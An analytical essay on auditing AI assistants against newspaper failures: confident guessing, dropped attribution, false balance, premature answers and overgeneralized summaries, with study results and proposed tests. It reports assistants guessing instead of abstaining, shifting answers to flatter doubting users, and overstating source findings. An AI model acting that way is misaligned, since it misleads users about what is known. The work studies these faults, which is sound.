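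AA-Omniscience tests models without search and with an instruction to abstain when unsure. Neither condition matches how people use assistants, so an auditor needs to test the product itself.

1. Collect several hundred questions on subjects that users ask about, from well-known facts to obscure ones, each with a short answer that somebody has checked.
2. Put them to the assistant exactly as a user would. Then repeat them with search off, to see what it does when it can't look something up.
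3. Grade each answer as right, partly right, wrong or an abstention. Report accuracy and the guessing rate separately.
4. Ask each question several times in new conversations. A lucky guess counts as knowledge the first time, but the answer will probably change on later attempts, as it did with Kalai's birthday.
5. Run the questions again with the penalty written into each one, as Kalai and colleagues propose, at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. An assistant that can judge its own knowledge should abstain more often as the threshold rises.

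The auditor should also have someone record how sure each answer sounds before anyone checks whether it is right. Suppose an assistant gives 150 unhedged answers and 50 hedged with words such as "probably". If 85% of the unhedged answers are right but only 50% of the hedged ones are, users can tell from the hedges when to be careful. If both groups are right 76% of the time, total accuracy is about the same, but users learn nothing from the hedges.

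A hundred questions are enough to catch an assistant that guesses often. If it misses 40 of them, a measured guessing rate of 59% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so it is clearly different from 4% but not from 50%. Reliably telling 59% from 50% would take roughly 480 missed questions per assistant, which means asking each one about 1,200 questions if it misses 40% of them.

Reporters seldom write from memory, so quizzing them would reveal little about newspapers. A closer equivalent would compare stories on the same subject by specialists and generalists, with the bylines removed. Experts would mark the wrong statements, and other readers would rate how sure each statement sounds. If the generalists made more mistakes but sounded just as sure, that would directly show the press failure.

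Tests that use short factual questions also miss some of the ways an assistant can sound better informed than it is. For example, it may accept a false premise in the user's question, and this needs a separate test.

### When the model has the documents

A generalist reporter's one good protection against ignorance is to name whoever made a claim. A courts reporter cannot judge a residents' group's claim that household filters are useless, but can write that the group said so. Readers then know whose opinion it is and can discount it. If the reporter leaves out the name, the newspaper endorses a claim that nobody there could check.

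AI tools quite often remove the name. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM on a reporting task. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, mostly news articles and legal papers, and asked each tool five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases. Each tool answered from sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which could not take more than 100. One of the researchers compared the 40 responses with the documents sentence by sentence.

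Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. Typically, the tools turned someone's opinion into a general statement. For example, a senator's view from a hearing became a plain assertion that TikTok was dangerous. The tools also described documents in ways the text did not support, such as by saying that an article was for a general audience. Most of the faults did not involve invented names or numbers, although several included made-up quotations.

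With only 40 responses, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 45%. The study also covers only one topic, one person judged the responses, and the companies have since replaced the models. It is better evidence that the fault exists than of how common it is now. But it shows, as AA-Omniscience cannot, that a model can have the right document, report every name and number correctly, and still sound more certain than the document does.

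An auditor can easily adapt the method by finding the passage behind each sentence in an answer, noting who makes the claim there, and checking whether the answer still names that person or organisation. The auditor can report the number of missing names alongside the number of factual errors, since a conventional fact-check might pass every sentence with a missing name. The same check works on newspaper stories if the reporter's notes or documents are available. Tests for oversimplification should cover a different fault, in which the answer keeps the source's claim but drops the limits on it.

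### How tone and length affect trust

An assured tone does little harm if readers ignore it. Experiments suggest that they don't.

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the engine's mistakes. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

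In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanation, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect how sure the model was internally, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

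Both experiments used old models, but the results are about human readers, who change more slowly than models do. Neither experiment used news, and people who follow a story closely may respond differently from people answering test questions.

These results also suggest why a company might leave the tone as it is. Hedging makes users more accurate but lowers their trust in the product, and the company sees the loss of trust in its ratings long before anyone measures the accuracy. Newspapers face a similar problem with corrections. In research that News Co/Lab describes, corrections left readers better informed but less trusting of the outlet.

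### Does this failure carry over?

AI assistants do show signs of authority without expertise. Several leading models give a false answer to at least half of the questions they can't get right, even when told to abstain if unsure, and AI tools present other people's opinions as fact. But one model's false-answer rate is 4%, so the failure is not inherent to the technology, and an auditor should expect large differences between products and between versions of the same product. Nobody has given assistants and newspapers the same test, so we don't know whether assistants are worse.

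The causes are mostly different for reporters and models. The courts reporter lacks background and time, and would probably write a better story with more of either. A model with more knowledge has fewer occasions to guess, but it can still guess when it doesn't know the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, has high accuracy and a 59% rate. The better-supported explanation for models is that their training and testing reward guessing over abstaining. Reporters may feel a weaker version of the same pressure, since an editor with space to fill has little use for a story about a question nobody could answer.

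Newspapers' main remedy, assigning the story to a specialist, therefore works poorly for AI assistants. A model with more training in water chemistry would give better answers about nitrate but might still produce confident guesses about whatever its training hadn't covered. Penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions is more promising, and a small experiment by Damani and colleagues successfully tested a related idea. The older newspaper rule that every opinion must be attributed to a named source should also be easier to apply to AI assistants. NotebookLM's lower error rate is encouraging, but it differed from the other tools in more than its citations, so a proper trial would have to run the same model with and without a requirement to name its sources.

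## Testing for false balance

Naming the source of a claim protects readers when the reporter cannot judge it, but it doesn't tell them whom to believe. In the invented county, the courts reporter quotes the university chemist, who has measured what filters do to nitrate, and then a member of the residents' group, who thinks filters are useless. Both quotations are accurate and attributed. A reader who knows nothing else will probably conclude that opinion on filters is divided, although only the chemist has any measurements.

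An AI assistant can create the same false balance by writing that "some experts" think one thing while "others" disagree. Comparing the answer with its sources may not reveal the problem, so the auditor needs to know beforehand how much weight each view deserves.

### Why reporters balance

Quoting both sides makes a reporter look neutral, which matters to a newspaper that wants readers of all political views. It also spares the reporter from judging the evidence. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) cites the communication researchers Dunwoody and Peters, who called balance a surrogate for checking whether claims are valid. They argued that the typical journalist has neither the time nor the expertise to check. The courts reporter who quotes the residents' group after the chemist can file by four o'clock and defend the story against complaints from either of them.

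The journalist Ross Gelbspan, whom Boykoff and Boykoff quote, argued that giving both sides equal weight is a fundamental check on bias in coverage of political and social disputes, but misleads readers about scientific ones, where the evidence may be very uneven.

People who know about journalists' habit of false balance can exploit it. In a draft plan leaked in 1998, oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups proposed recruiting scientists who shared the industry's views on climate and training them in public relations. The plan included a media budget of $600,000, and one measure of its success was to be the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

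### How newspapers covered climate change

Boykoff and Boykoff found 3,543 news stories about global warming published from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. They took a random sample of 636 and classified how each story treated the claim that people were contributing to the warming. During this period, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses the research, concluded with growing confidence that people were.

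Of the 340 stories on this question, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the human contribution and to the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain the warming. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, the approach Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. The rest split evenly between those that presented only the human contribution and those that emphasised doubts about it.

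Most stories in 1988 and 1989 emphasised the human contribution. Equal treatment became common in 1990, the year of the IPCC's first assessment. By then a small group of sceptics had become prominent, and government officials, often using the sceptics' findings, had overtaken scientists as the most-cited sources. False balance spread while the scientific evidence was getting stronger, which suggests that reporters were following the political dispute.

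Boykoff and Boykoff also found that 78% of relevant stories gave balanced accounts of what to do about warming, which they also counted as bias. The blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that newspapers had a false-balance problem but objects that the study confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection seems right, because scientists can estimate the effects of emissions, but whether a government should force companies to cut them also depends on how people weigh present costs against future harm. The 53% figure is therefore better evidence of false balance.

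Later writers often cited that figure as if it described current newspapers. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) updated it by classifying articles from 17 newspapers in the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

| How the article treated human influence on the climate | 1988–2002 (340 articles) | 2005–2019 (2,662 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted or emphasised it | 41% | 90% |
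| Gave it and natural causes roughly equal standing | 53% | 6% |
| Doubted it or played it down | 6% | 4% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. The later study included letters and opinion pieces, and it counted articles as accurate if they took human influence for granted, as a report on a senator's plans for a bill to cut emissions might. But these differences in method are unlikely to explain a fall from 53% to 6%. McAllister and colleagues describe an earlier follow-up, which found that US newspapers still diverged significantly from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004, and that the divergence declined over the next two years.

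False balance on the causes of climate change has become uncommon in large English-language newspapers, though some changed less than others. In Canada's National Post, 71% of articles were accurate and 20% denied human influence or played it down. Reporters may still use false balance on subjects where researchers have not tracked it for thirty years.

### What balance does to readers

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed 393 Americans a statement about economics and the exact percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. One statement was that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 93% of the panel agreed with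 it while 2% disagreed.

For statements with this much support, participants who read the two comments thought the economists agreed less, even though the percentages were on the same screen. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. When the economists were divided, the comments made little difference.

The effect was modest, and the earlier experiments Koehler reviews had mixed results, so a quoted dissenter will not always mislead people. But the effect could be larger for newspaper readers, who seldom get a table of expert opinion beside the quotations.

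Imundo (2021) describes three experiments in which contrarian views on climate change lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when shown alongside the consensus view and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. When participants then read a statement about the broader consensus, they gave the contrarians less weight, according to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*. Together with Koehler's result, this suggests that telling readers where most experts stand reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

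### Choosing and asking the questions

An auditor needs both settled questions, on which nearly all relevant experts agree, and contested ones, on which they are divided. An assistant that always backs the majority would do well on a test with only settled questions, and one that balances everything would do well on a test with only contested questions. Questions about what people ought to do belong in a separate group because expert agreement can't settle them.

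The auditor should sort the questions using outside evidence, such as an expert survey or a scientific assessment, before seeing any answers. Questions are easy to misclassify. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) includes whether human activity is the main cause of climate change among its "opinion-based" topics, along with abortion. Under that classification, an answer that gave both sides of the climate question equal space would look like good behaviour.

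Each question also needs a neutral version. *MillStone* (2025), a test of how open-minded language models are, gives "Is Evolution a proven theory?" as an example of a prompt that is not neutral, presumably because it names only one position. Its own templates name both positions and come in pairs that differ only in which position is first. If the answer changes with the order, the assistant is responding to the wording.

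To simulate a doubtful user, the auditor adds a sentence such as "I think this is exaggerated" and leaves the question unchanged. A version in which the user expresses worry instead is a useful control, and *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) includes one. If worry changes the answers as much as doubt does, the assistant is reacting to any user who expresses a feeling.

Requests to argue for one side need a different standard. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets a separate neutrality standard for each kind of prompt. Under its standard for these requests, writing the argument counts as neutral and refusing counts as a failure.

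### Scoring the answers

For *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of two online encyclopedias, the researchers adapted Wikipedia's neutrality rule. A neutral article presents significant viewpoints in proportion. It doesn't exaggerate fringe views, and it doesn't state seriously contested claims as facts. An auditor can apply this to an assistant by recording:

- **Space:** the share of the argument that presents each side's case. Words that rebut a view do not count as space for it.
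- **Order:** which view comes first.
- **Endorsement:** whether the answer says correctly where the experts stand.

Koehler's economists provide the numbers for an example. If the auditor leaves out those who were uncertain, 2% of the rest disagreed with the carbon tax statement (2 out of 95). On the claim that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 49% disagreed (36 out of 74). Suppose the auditor asks an assistant about each claim 50 times as a neutral user and 50 times as a user who doubts it. These results are invented:

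| Claim | User | Experts who disagree | Space for disagreement | Disagreement comes first | Says correctly where experts stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax is cheaper | Neutral | 2% | 15% | 4% | 90% |
| Carbon tax is cheaper | Doubter | 2% | 45% | 30% | 40% |
| Higher minimum wage costs jobs | Neutral | 49% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Higher minimum wage costs jobs | Doubter | 49% | 75% | 80% | 30% |

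When the user is neutral, the dissenting view on the carbon tax gets a share of the answer 13 percentage points larger than its share of expert support. This is no cause for concern, since a proportional 2% of a 200-word answer would be four words, too few to explain anything. When the user expresses doubt, the excess grows to 43 points, and most answers no longer say that nearly all the economists agree. The user's doubt caused this false balance, because nothing else in the question changed.

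On the minimum wage, the same kind of doubt moves the answers 26 points past the expert share. Most no longer say that economists are divided, and instead present a contested claim as if experts had rejected it. Sycophancy could explain the errors on both topics, although only the carbon tax answers look balanced.

Endorsement probably matters most, because a first sentence saying that 93% of the economists took the other side will correct much of the wrong impression, even if the answer gives the doubter's view half its space. Order probably matters least. In Koehler's experiment, it made no clear difference to how much agreement people perceived, though they were more willing to base policy on expert opinion if the comment from the economist who agreed came first.

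Asking one question 50 times mainly shows how the assistant handles that question, so a real audit should cover many subjects. Reliably detecting a drop in correct endorsements from 90% to 80% would take about 200 answers to each version.

### Three small models and a doubting user

Cheon's study (July 2026) is the largest direct test of whether a doubting user pushes models into false balance. It collected 135,000 single-turn answers about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The simulated user was neutral, worried, mildly doubtful or strongly doubtful.

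None of the models retreated to false balance. On climate change, Llama asserted the consensus almost three times as often with a strongly doubtful user as with a neutral one. Qwen showed a smaller increase and a softer tone, while Mistral hardly changed. Cheon also examined the models' internal computations and found that Mistral's, unlike those of the other two, did not clearly distinguish a neutral user from a doubter, so its steady answers were not evidence that it could resist pressure.

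When a doubtful user repeated a myth, Llama rebutted it more strongly than it did for a neutral user if the myth was about climate, but more weakly if it was about vaccines. Qwen showed no such reversal.

Longer conversations also showed changes that did not appear in single answers. Over five turns with an increasingly sceptical user, Llama's statements of basic climate facts weakened by 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while its corrections of myths became 0.50 points firmer. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Qwen's answers weakened most overall, by 0.22 points.

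The vaccine result depends on counting certain kinds of phrases, and a model can refute a myth without using them. The five-turn results come from a modest number of questions. Most importantly, the models tested are far smaller than those in leading assistants, which may behave differently. The study is more useful for designing an audit, with several subjects and several turns, than for predicting what an audit of ChatGPT would find.

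### What leading assistants do

Adas and colleagues tested six models, including three commercial ones (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano). A simulated user stated a belief and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. If the belief had no influence, answers would match it 50% of the time. The rates were 52% for Claude, 50% for Gemini and 54% for GPT-5 Nano, so a stated belief had very little effect. When the user told the models to focus on evidence for or against the belief, Claude's answers followed that instruction 59% of the time and Gemini's 84%. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much space a model would give each side or which side it would put first, so the test could have missed a shift to false balance in longer answers.

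*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) tested how assistants treat a fringe view that sounds like science by asking models to rate a statement's scientific credibility from 0 to 100. The statement began with accepted ideas about how evolution favours relatives and moved on to an unsupported claim that migration erodes the genetic interests of ethnic groups. In November 2025, through the interface for software developers, the average scores were 15 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 36 from GPT-5.1, and 75 from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. A model that treated the claim as an open question would presumably have scored it near 50, so Grok's answer was worse than false balance.

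Every model rated a basic statement of evolutionary consensus at 95 or more and a discredited theory at 5 or less, so Grok was not generally ignorant of the science. Grok's ratings also depended on where and when the researchers asked. By February 2026 its website was usually returning 0 for the disputed claim, while the developer interface still returned 75. This was only one claim, and a single number is a crude summary of an answer, but the difference shows that auditors have to test the product people use and test it again later.

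In the BBC's first study of AI assistants, Gemini gave a plainer example of false balance. Asked whether the nurse Lucy Letby was innocent, it wrote that each individual should decide whether to believe she was innocent or guilty, Press Gazette reported. Nieman Lab notes that the answer left out her convictions for murder and attempted murder, so it gave the court's verdict no more weight than a reader's opinion. An answer with due weight would have started with the convictions. If experts disputed the evidence, it could then have said who they were and what they disputed.

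The Letby answer is one of 362 in that study and came from a 2024 model. It proves that a leading assistant could produce false balance without pressure from a doubter, but not that it often did.

### Contested views presented as settled

An assistant can also make the opposite error and present one side of a real dispute as the answer. Adas and colleagues found that models asked about abortion or the Second World War often justified their yes-or-no answers with arguments from one side only. But the prompts demanded a yes or no and a brief explanation, which left little room for the other side.

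*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides more natural evidence, from 7,434 Americans who rated AI answers on 20 divisive issues. One participant complained that Claude had called the opposing view on birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend". Whether that was an error depends on what Claude was judging. An AI can be right to take sides on what a constitution says, since lawyers may largely agree about that, but wrong to take sides on what it ought to say, where voters may disagree.

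An auditor who tests only for false balance will miss this error, and a company that trains a model to avoid this error may make false balance more common. Any audit report should therefore give the rates of both errors together.

### The companies' own tests

AI companies have mostly tested for political even-handedness, which is a different standard from due weight. In what Anthropic calls paired prompts, it sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and compares the answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), it also looks at how well the model engages with opposing views and how often it refuses to answer.

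In November 2025 Anthropic published results from an automated version with 1,350 pairs. The news summary *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 and Llama 4 and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Claude also did the grading, so Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

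In October 2025, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reported that GPT-5 showed less political bias than the company's earlier models. The test excluded behaviour tied to web search. That is a large omission for news, because the search step determines which views reach the answer.

These companies were also under political pressure. Stray and colleagues note that in July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's announcement came during the Trump administration's intensifying campaign against "woke AI". A company that wants government contracts has a clear reason to score well on political neutrality, but no comparable reason to measure whether its model gives due weight to evidence.

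The study by Stray and colleagues is the most substantial independent successor to the company tests. It defines a neutral answer as one that people on both sides approve of as highly and as equally as possible. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's usual answers scored 0.72 with the more liberal side of each issue and 0.60 with the more conservative side. The gap was in the same direction but smaller for Claude, Gemini and Llama, and close to zero for Grok. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 write one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs, the scores were 0.69 and 0.68. People rated answers that took their own side at about 0.75, only slightly higher than the balanced answers.

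### Is even treatment itself false balance?

The case for even treatment is strongest on questions of value. No expert can establish whether abortion should be legal, and an assistant that quietly favoured one answer could influence many people. Stray and colleagues argue that neutrality exists to keep the trust of people who disagree, and their results suggest that balanced answers can do this. Some participants complained of "both-sides-ism". One insisted that school vouchers have no second side, but this is an opinion about policy and does not show that the answer misrepresented any evidence.

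The objection to paired tests is that they reward equal treatment regardless of the evidence. Suppose one user asks why vaccines are safe and another asks why they are dangerous. A model that answered both with equal depth and conviction would look even-handed, but the second answer would be badly misleading. Approval ratings have a similar weakness because people on both sides can approve of a false statement.

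Politicians can also make a settled question politically divisive by disputing it. American newspapers began to balance competing claims about the causes of climate change after officials and organised sceptics challenged the science. An assistant that stayed neutral on any question the public disagreed about would be vulnerable to the same tactic.

Stray and colleagues avoid much of this problem by asking about values, such as whether people favour a carbon tax, rather than about facts, such as whether the climate is changing. But answers to value questions usually include claims of fact. Someone who asks whether the country should have a carbon tax should get a fair account of both positions and also learn that 93% of the economists in Koehler's panel thought it a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules. Giving both sides equal weight is fair on the policy choice but would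 be false balance on the claim about cost. A single neutrality score for the whole answer doesn't distinguish between these cases, so an auditor should score the claims of fact separately.

### How far false balance carries over

Assistants can produce false balance, as the Letby answer did, but there is no good estimate of how often they do. It is probably rare on plain scientific facts, since every model that Scarso and colleagues tested rated the basic consensus correctly. An auditor is more likely to find it in claims that mix sound science with an unsupported conclusion, in legal cases and in long conversations.

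False balance in journalism and in AI models has only some causes in common. A courts reporter balances the chemist and the residents' group because the reporter can't tell who is right. Models often have the relevant knowledge, so ignorance explains less of their false balance. The wish to look neutral may explain more, given what companies test for and what the US government demands. Researchers could check this by varying how strongly a model's training or instructions reward even-handedness and then counting false balance on settled questions. The closest thing to such an experiment happened by accident in November 2025, when Grok's website began to rate the ethnic-interests claim consistently at 70 to 75. Its scores had been erratic two weeks earlier, and no change of version was announced. In between, Elon Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's instructions. This suggests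 the instructions were the cause, but xAI published no explanation.

The best remedy from journalism is to say where the experts stand. Experiments show that this helps readers, and a company could easily add it to its written rules for model behaviour. It would work only if the assistant had a reliable source for expert opinion on each subject. Without one, the assistant might claim a consensus that does not exist, so any trial should include contested questions as well as settled ones.

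## Testing for haste and oversimplification

An answer can attribute every claim and give each view its due weight, and still mislead because the writer didn't wait for a fact or left out a condition. These two faults need separate tests, although people often treat them as one because newspaper deadlines encourage both.

Suppose a tanker overturns beside the invented county's reservoir at nine in the morning. The water authority takes samples and expects results at four. If the newspaper reports on its website at noon that the water is contaminated, it has published too early, because nobody knows yet. Waiting for the results would have fixed that story. It would not have helped with the nitrate story, because the study included the six-month condition on its filter finding from the start, and an editor short of space could cut it on any day. An auditor can usually tell haste from oversimplification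 by asking whether the missing fact was available when the writer wrote.

### Answering before the facts are known

After a gunman shot US congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in Arizona in January 2011, NPR reported that she had died. Other national outlets repeated the report while she was in surgery. She survived. Accuracy audits cannot show how common such mistakes are, because they count errors without recording what anyone could have known at the time. When news sources blame deadline pressure for an error, they could mean haste or oversimplification.

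Assistants make this mistake too. On September 10, 2025, a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah, and the authorities did not name a suspect until two days later. CBS News analysed Grok's public replies to users' questions on the social network X. It found ten that named the wrong person as the suspect before the authorities had named anyone, and a dozen from the day after the killing that said Kirk was alive.

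These are different errors. No reliable answer existed when Grok named a suspect, so it should have abstained. But Kirk's death had been public for hours when Grok denied it, so that answer was out of date. A reporter can wait until there is something to report, whereas people question an assistant as soon as they hear a rumour, and it usually replies. The CBS count gives no error rate, because it leaves out the correct replies. The test by Suzgun and colleagues doesn't give one either, because its questions came from published BBC reports and so had settled answers.

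An auditor can prepare a test before an attack or disaster happens, because the questions that follow are predictable: how many people died, who did it, and whether the danger is over. After the event, the auditor asks the assistant each question every half hour for two days, saves the answers with the time, and later works out when a reliable source first confirmed each fact. A firm answer given before then is premature, even if it turns out to be right. An answer that still gives the old information an hour or two after the confirmation is out of date.

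The auditor should report the two rates separately, because lowering one can raise the other. An assistant that waits for three outlets to confirm a death will falsely announce fewer deaths, but it will also take longer to stop describing people who have died as alive.

### Qualifications lost before the deadline

Health research is a good place to study lost qualifications because news stories can be compared with a fixed text, the journal article. For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the articles behind them and 668 news stories. They checked the releases and stories for advice more direct than the article's, causal claims about correlational findings that were stronger than the article's, and inflated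 conclusions about people from studies of animals, cells or simulations.

Many press releases were already exaggerated: 40% exaggerated advice, 33% exaggerated causal claims, and 36% exaggerated the results of animal and other non-human research. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. The figures were 58% and 17% for advice, and 86% and 10% for non-human research.

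Of 261 stories with causal claims, 92 followed a press release that overstated the cause and 169 followed one that did not. Applying the two percentages gives about 75 exaggerated stories in the first group and 30 in the second. So in roughly seven out of ten exaggerated stories, the press release had already overstated the cause.

So the newspaper's deadline is at most part of the explanation. It may still matter, since a reporter with more time could read the article and notice the difference. The study is also observational, and an exciting result might tempt the press officer and the reporter separately. Even so, the 18% is a better estimate of what reporters add on their own than the total is.

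### 4,900 summaries from ten models

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for a similar loss in language models. They had ten models summarize texts from leading journals such as Nature and the Lancet, and compared 4,900 summaries with the originals. Of these, 4,300 summarized abstracts, the short summaries at the top of research articles, and 600 summarized full articles. The researchers counted a conclusion as broad if it generalized in any of three ways. The nitrate study can illustrate them, starting from the sentence "filters less than six months old halved nitrate in the homes tested":

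- A generic statement applies the result to a whole category without saying how many or which members: "filters reduce nitrate".
- A present-tense statement turns what happened in one sample into something that happens now: "new filters halve nitrate".
- A recommendation turns a finding into advice: "parents should filter tap water".

Peters and Chin-Yee judged the summaries against the original texts. They did not check whether the evidence justified each broad conclusion, so a broad conclusion could still be true. Their standard is reasonable because a user who asks for a summary hasn't asked the model to extend the findings.

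On 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had broad conclusions to begin with, the results depended on the model and the instruction.

| Summaries with broad conclusions, out of 100 | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

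ChatGPT-4o's figure of 80 counts all its summaries with broad conclusions, including those of abstracts that were already broad. Of the 80 abstracts with only narrow conclusions, the model broadened 61, or about three quarters, after an explicit request for accuracy. Of the 20 broad abstracts, it narrowed one and kept 19 broad, which brings the total to 61 + 19 = 80 broad summaries.

Across the models, a request to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make models more likely to produce them, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this.

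The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles in NEJM Journal Watch, where experts summarize research for other experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times higher for the models. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of the experts' summaries were broad, for example, odds 4.85 times higher would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries were, a little over twice the experts' share.

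The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely to be broad. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, says much the same, and adds that models produced "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure comes from one model under the least successful instruction, and it measures breadth rather than inaccuracy. Sumner's team found similar exaggeration in other university press releases.

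None of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, but this doesn't show that their summaries were faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad summaries out of 100, twice the number among the abstracts, and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41. The study classifies ChatGPT-4.5 as one of six models that overgeneralized and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of four that didn't, because the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 4.7% for ChatGPT-4.5 and 6.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under the paper's 2.5% threshold for this analysis, neither would count as overgeneralizing. Claude 2, with 19 broad summaries, is the clearest case of a model that kept to its source.

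### Tests of models from 2026

Companies have replaced all ten models. The closest follow-up on newer ones is by Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, who measured a neighbouring fault. Changing "the patients tested" to "patients" widens a claim's scope, while changing "may cause" to "causes" makes it more certain. The researchers gave models 397 one-sentence research findings and asked them to rewrite each as if for the New York Times. Another model then judged which version sounded more certain. The newest and largest models from three companies gave these results:

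| Model | Certainty changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 20% |

GPT-5.4 made claims sound less certain twice as often as it made them sound more certain. A test for exaggeration alone would have given it a good score and missed most of these changes.

The judge was an OpenAI model and could have favoured GPT-5.4. However, it matched the average human rating better than a typical individual rater did, though people agreed only weakly with one another about which sentence sounded surer. Belem and colleagues also ran the judge on real news reports of the same findings, and it marked a change in 24% of them, a lower rate than for any model they tested. But the task was not the same, because the reporters had chosen their own wording and may have had other information.

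When smaller models worked on whole abstracts instead of single sentences, they changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims that the researchers could match to the original. They raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. This task is closer to what users ask for, but the researchers had not checked this version of the judge against human ratings.

The earlier study's advice to lower a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, now looks doubtful. In that study, Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at zero, the least random setting. But Belem and colleagues found that zero made changes in certainty more common in every model they tested. The studies measured different faults in different models, so both results could be right. An auditor should test the setting that the product uses and not assume that a lower one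 is safer.

The EBU's journalists also found news answers that omitted the scope of a claim. ChatGPT gave a figure of 25 extreme weather events out of 219, which implies that climate change had intensified 11% of them. It left out that researchers could examine only some of the events, and that the share among those was 86%. This made climate change look far less important than the evidence suggested. Perplexity described a gap in Czech surrogacy law as a ban. In a simpler case of overgeneralization, Full Fact saw chatbots apply regional UK rules too widely.

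An auditor should therefore check whether each claim matches its source on who or what it covers, the size of the effect, when it applied, the degree of certainty, and whether the source reported a cause or only a correlation. The auditor should record any difference, whether it makes the claim stronger or weaker. Someone who knows the subject should then mark the differences that could change what a reader does. For a parent with an old filter, the six-month condition probably matters more than anything else in the summary.

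### Professional writers try the tools

The press office of the journal Science tested whether ChatGPT Plus could write its summaries for reporters. The test began around the end of 2023 and lasted about a year. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led it, described it in the Grammar Girl podcast episode *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*. ChatGPT summarized about 64 papers that the staff had already covered, and the staff writers compared its versions with their own. The average scores were between two and three out of five. In *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?*, Eisenstadt (2025) concluded that ChatGPT did not meet the team's standards.

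ChatGPT has made one of the errors measured in the study of British press releases. In Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*, Eisenstadt recalled that a paper had found a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia, and ChatGPT proposed a headline saying that childhood obesity increases the risk. On the scale Sumner and colleagues used, that is the strongest kind of causal claim. Eisenstadt called it a beginner's mistake, although a third of the British universities' press releases overstated causes in a similar way.

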